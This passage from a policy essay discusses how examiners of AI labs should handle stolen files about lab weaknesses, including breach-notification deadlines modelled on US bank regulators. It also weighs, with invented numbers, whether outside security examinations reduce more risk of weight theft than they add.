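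Testing an examiner's security also produces a list of the examiner's weaknesses, which someone has to store. The testers can leave the list on the examiner's premises and take nothing away, just as the examiner leaves its own findings at the lab.

### A plan for the first days

If files are stolen, the labs need to know soon enough to change what the files describe. American bank regulators have promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this with the 36 hours that a binding rule gives banks, and notes that nobody can enforce the regulators' promise.

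The 72-hour limit matters less than when it starts. The period begins only when the agency has reason to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. Two months after the OCC learned of its own breach, it was still reading the stolen emails to find out whom they concerned, so it could have taken just as long without breaking the new promise.

An examiner of AI labs should warn every lab whose files an intruder could have reached, and its deadline for doing so should run from the first credible sign of the intrusion. To do that, it needs an up-to-date list of which lab's files are on which system, kept off the network, and a way to contact each lab without using the examiner's own email. It also has to tell its staff to stop collecting data from labs. According to the trade groups' letter, some OCC examiners still expected banks to submit sensitive data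 through the usual channels while headquarters was investigating the breach.

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. A lab might move its weights or replace its passwords unnecessarily, and after a few false alarms it may ignore a real one. A warning can also alert an intruder who is still reading the examiner's messages. The examiner can help the lab avoid some unneeded work by saying how sure it is, so that the lab can replace passwords when a theft is only suspected and wait for confirmation before rebuilding a storage system.

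### Whether outside examination adds more risk than it removes

The trade groups ended their letter by asking for a regulatory system that "does not introduce more risk than it mitigates." A lab could object more bluntly that it can already test itself with hired red teams working under its own rules, and that an outside examiner mostly makes copies of what the lab knows, adding the risk calculated in the opening.

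Thieves also use weaknesses that nobody has found. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* argues that reviews can lead to quick fixes and better procedures, and that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. It treats that risk fairly, but its main example is doubtful. It says that an insider at Amazon's cloud business found a fault during a compliance review and later used it to steal data from the bank Capital One. American prosecutors described a former Amazon employee who scanned from outside for badly configured accounts. The theft is better evidence in favor of reviews, since a good one might have found the fault first.

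Both arguments depend on whether an examination's benefit exceeds its harm. The benefit is the chance of theft without the examination, multiplied by the share of it that the resulting repairs remove. The harm is the chance that the findings leak, multiplied by how much a leak raises the chance of theft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has a 10 percent yearly chance of losing its weights and that the repairs remove 30 percent of it, or 3 percentage points. The three outsiders in the opening example have about a 19 percent chance of leaking the findings, so the examination is worth having unless a leak would raise the chance of theft by more than about 16 points. If the outsiders delete their copies after three months, their chance of a leak falls to about 5 percent, and the harm exceeds the benefit only if a leak adds more than about 60 points.

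The objection to examination is right where the lab already knows its weaknesses or won't repair the ones an examiner finds, because the benefit is then close to zero and any copy of the findings that leaves the building is a loss. It can also be right where one examiner holds current, detailed files on many labs, because spies will put more effort into stealing them. Defenders of examination are right where outsiders find weaknesses the lab missed and the lab repairs them before a thief could use a stolen copy.

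A lab's own judgment of which case it is in doesn't settle the matter. If a foreign state copies a dangerous model, people outside the lab will bear much of the harm, so a lab may decide, reasonably from its own point of view, to leave a weakness that the public would want fixed. An outsider who can require the repair changes that decision, but one who can only report the weakness may not.
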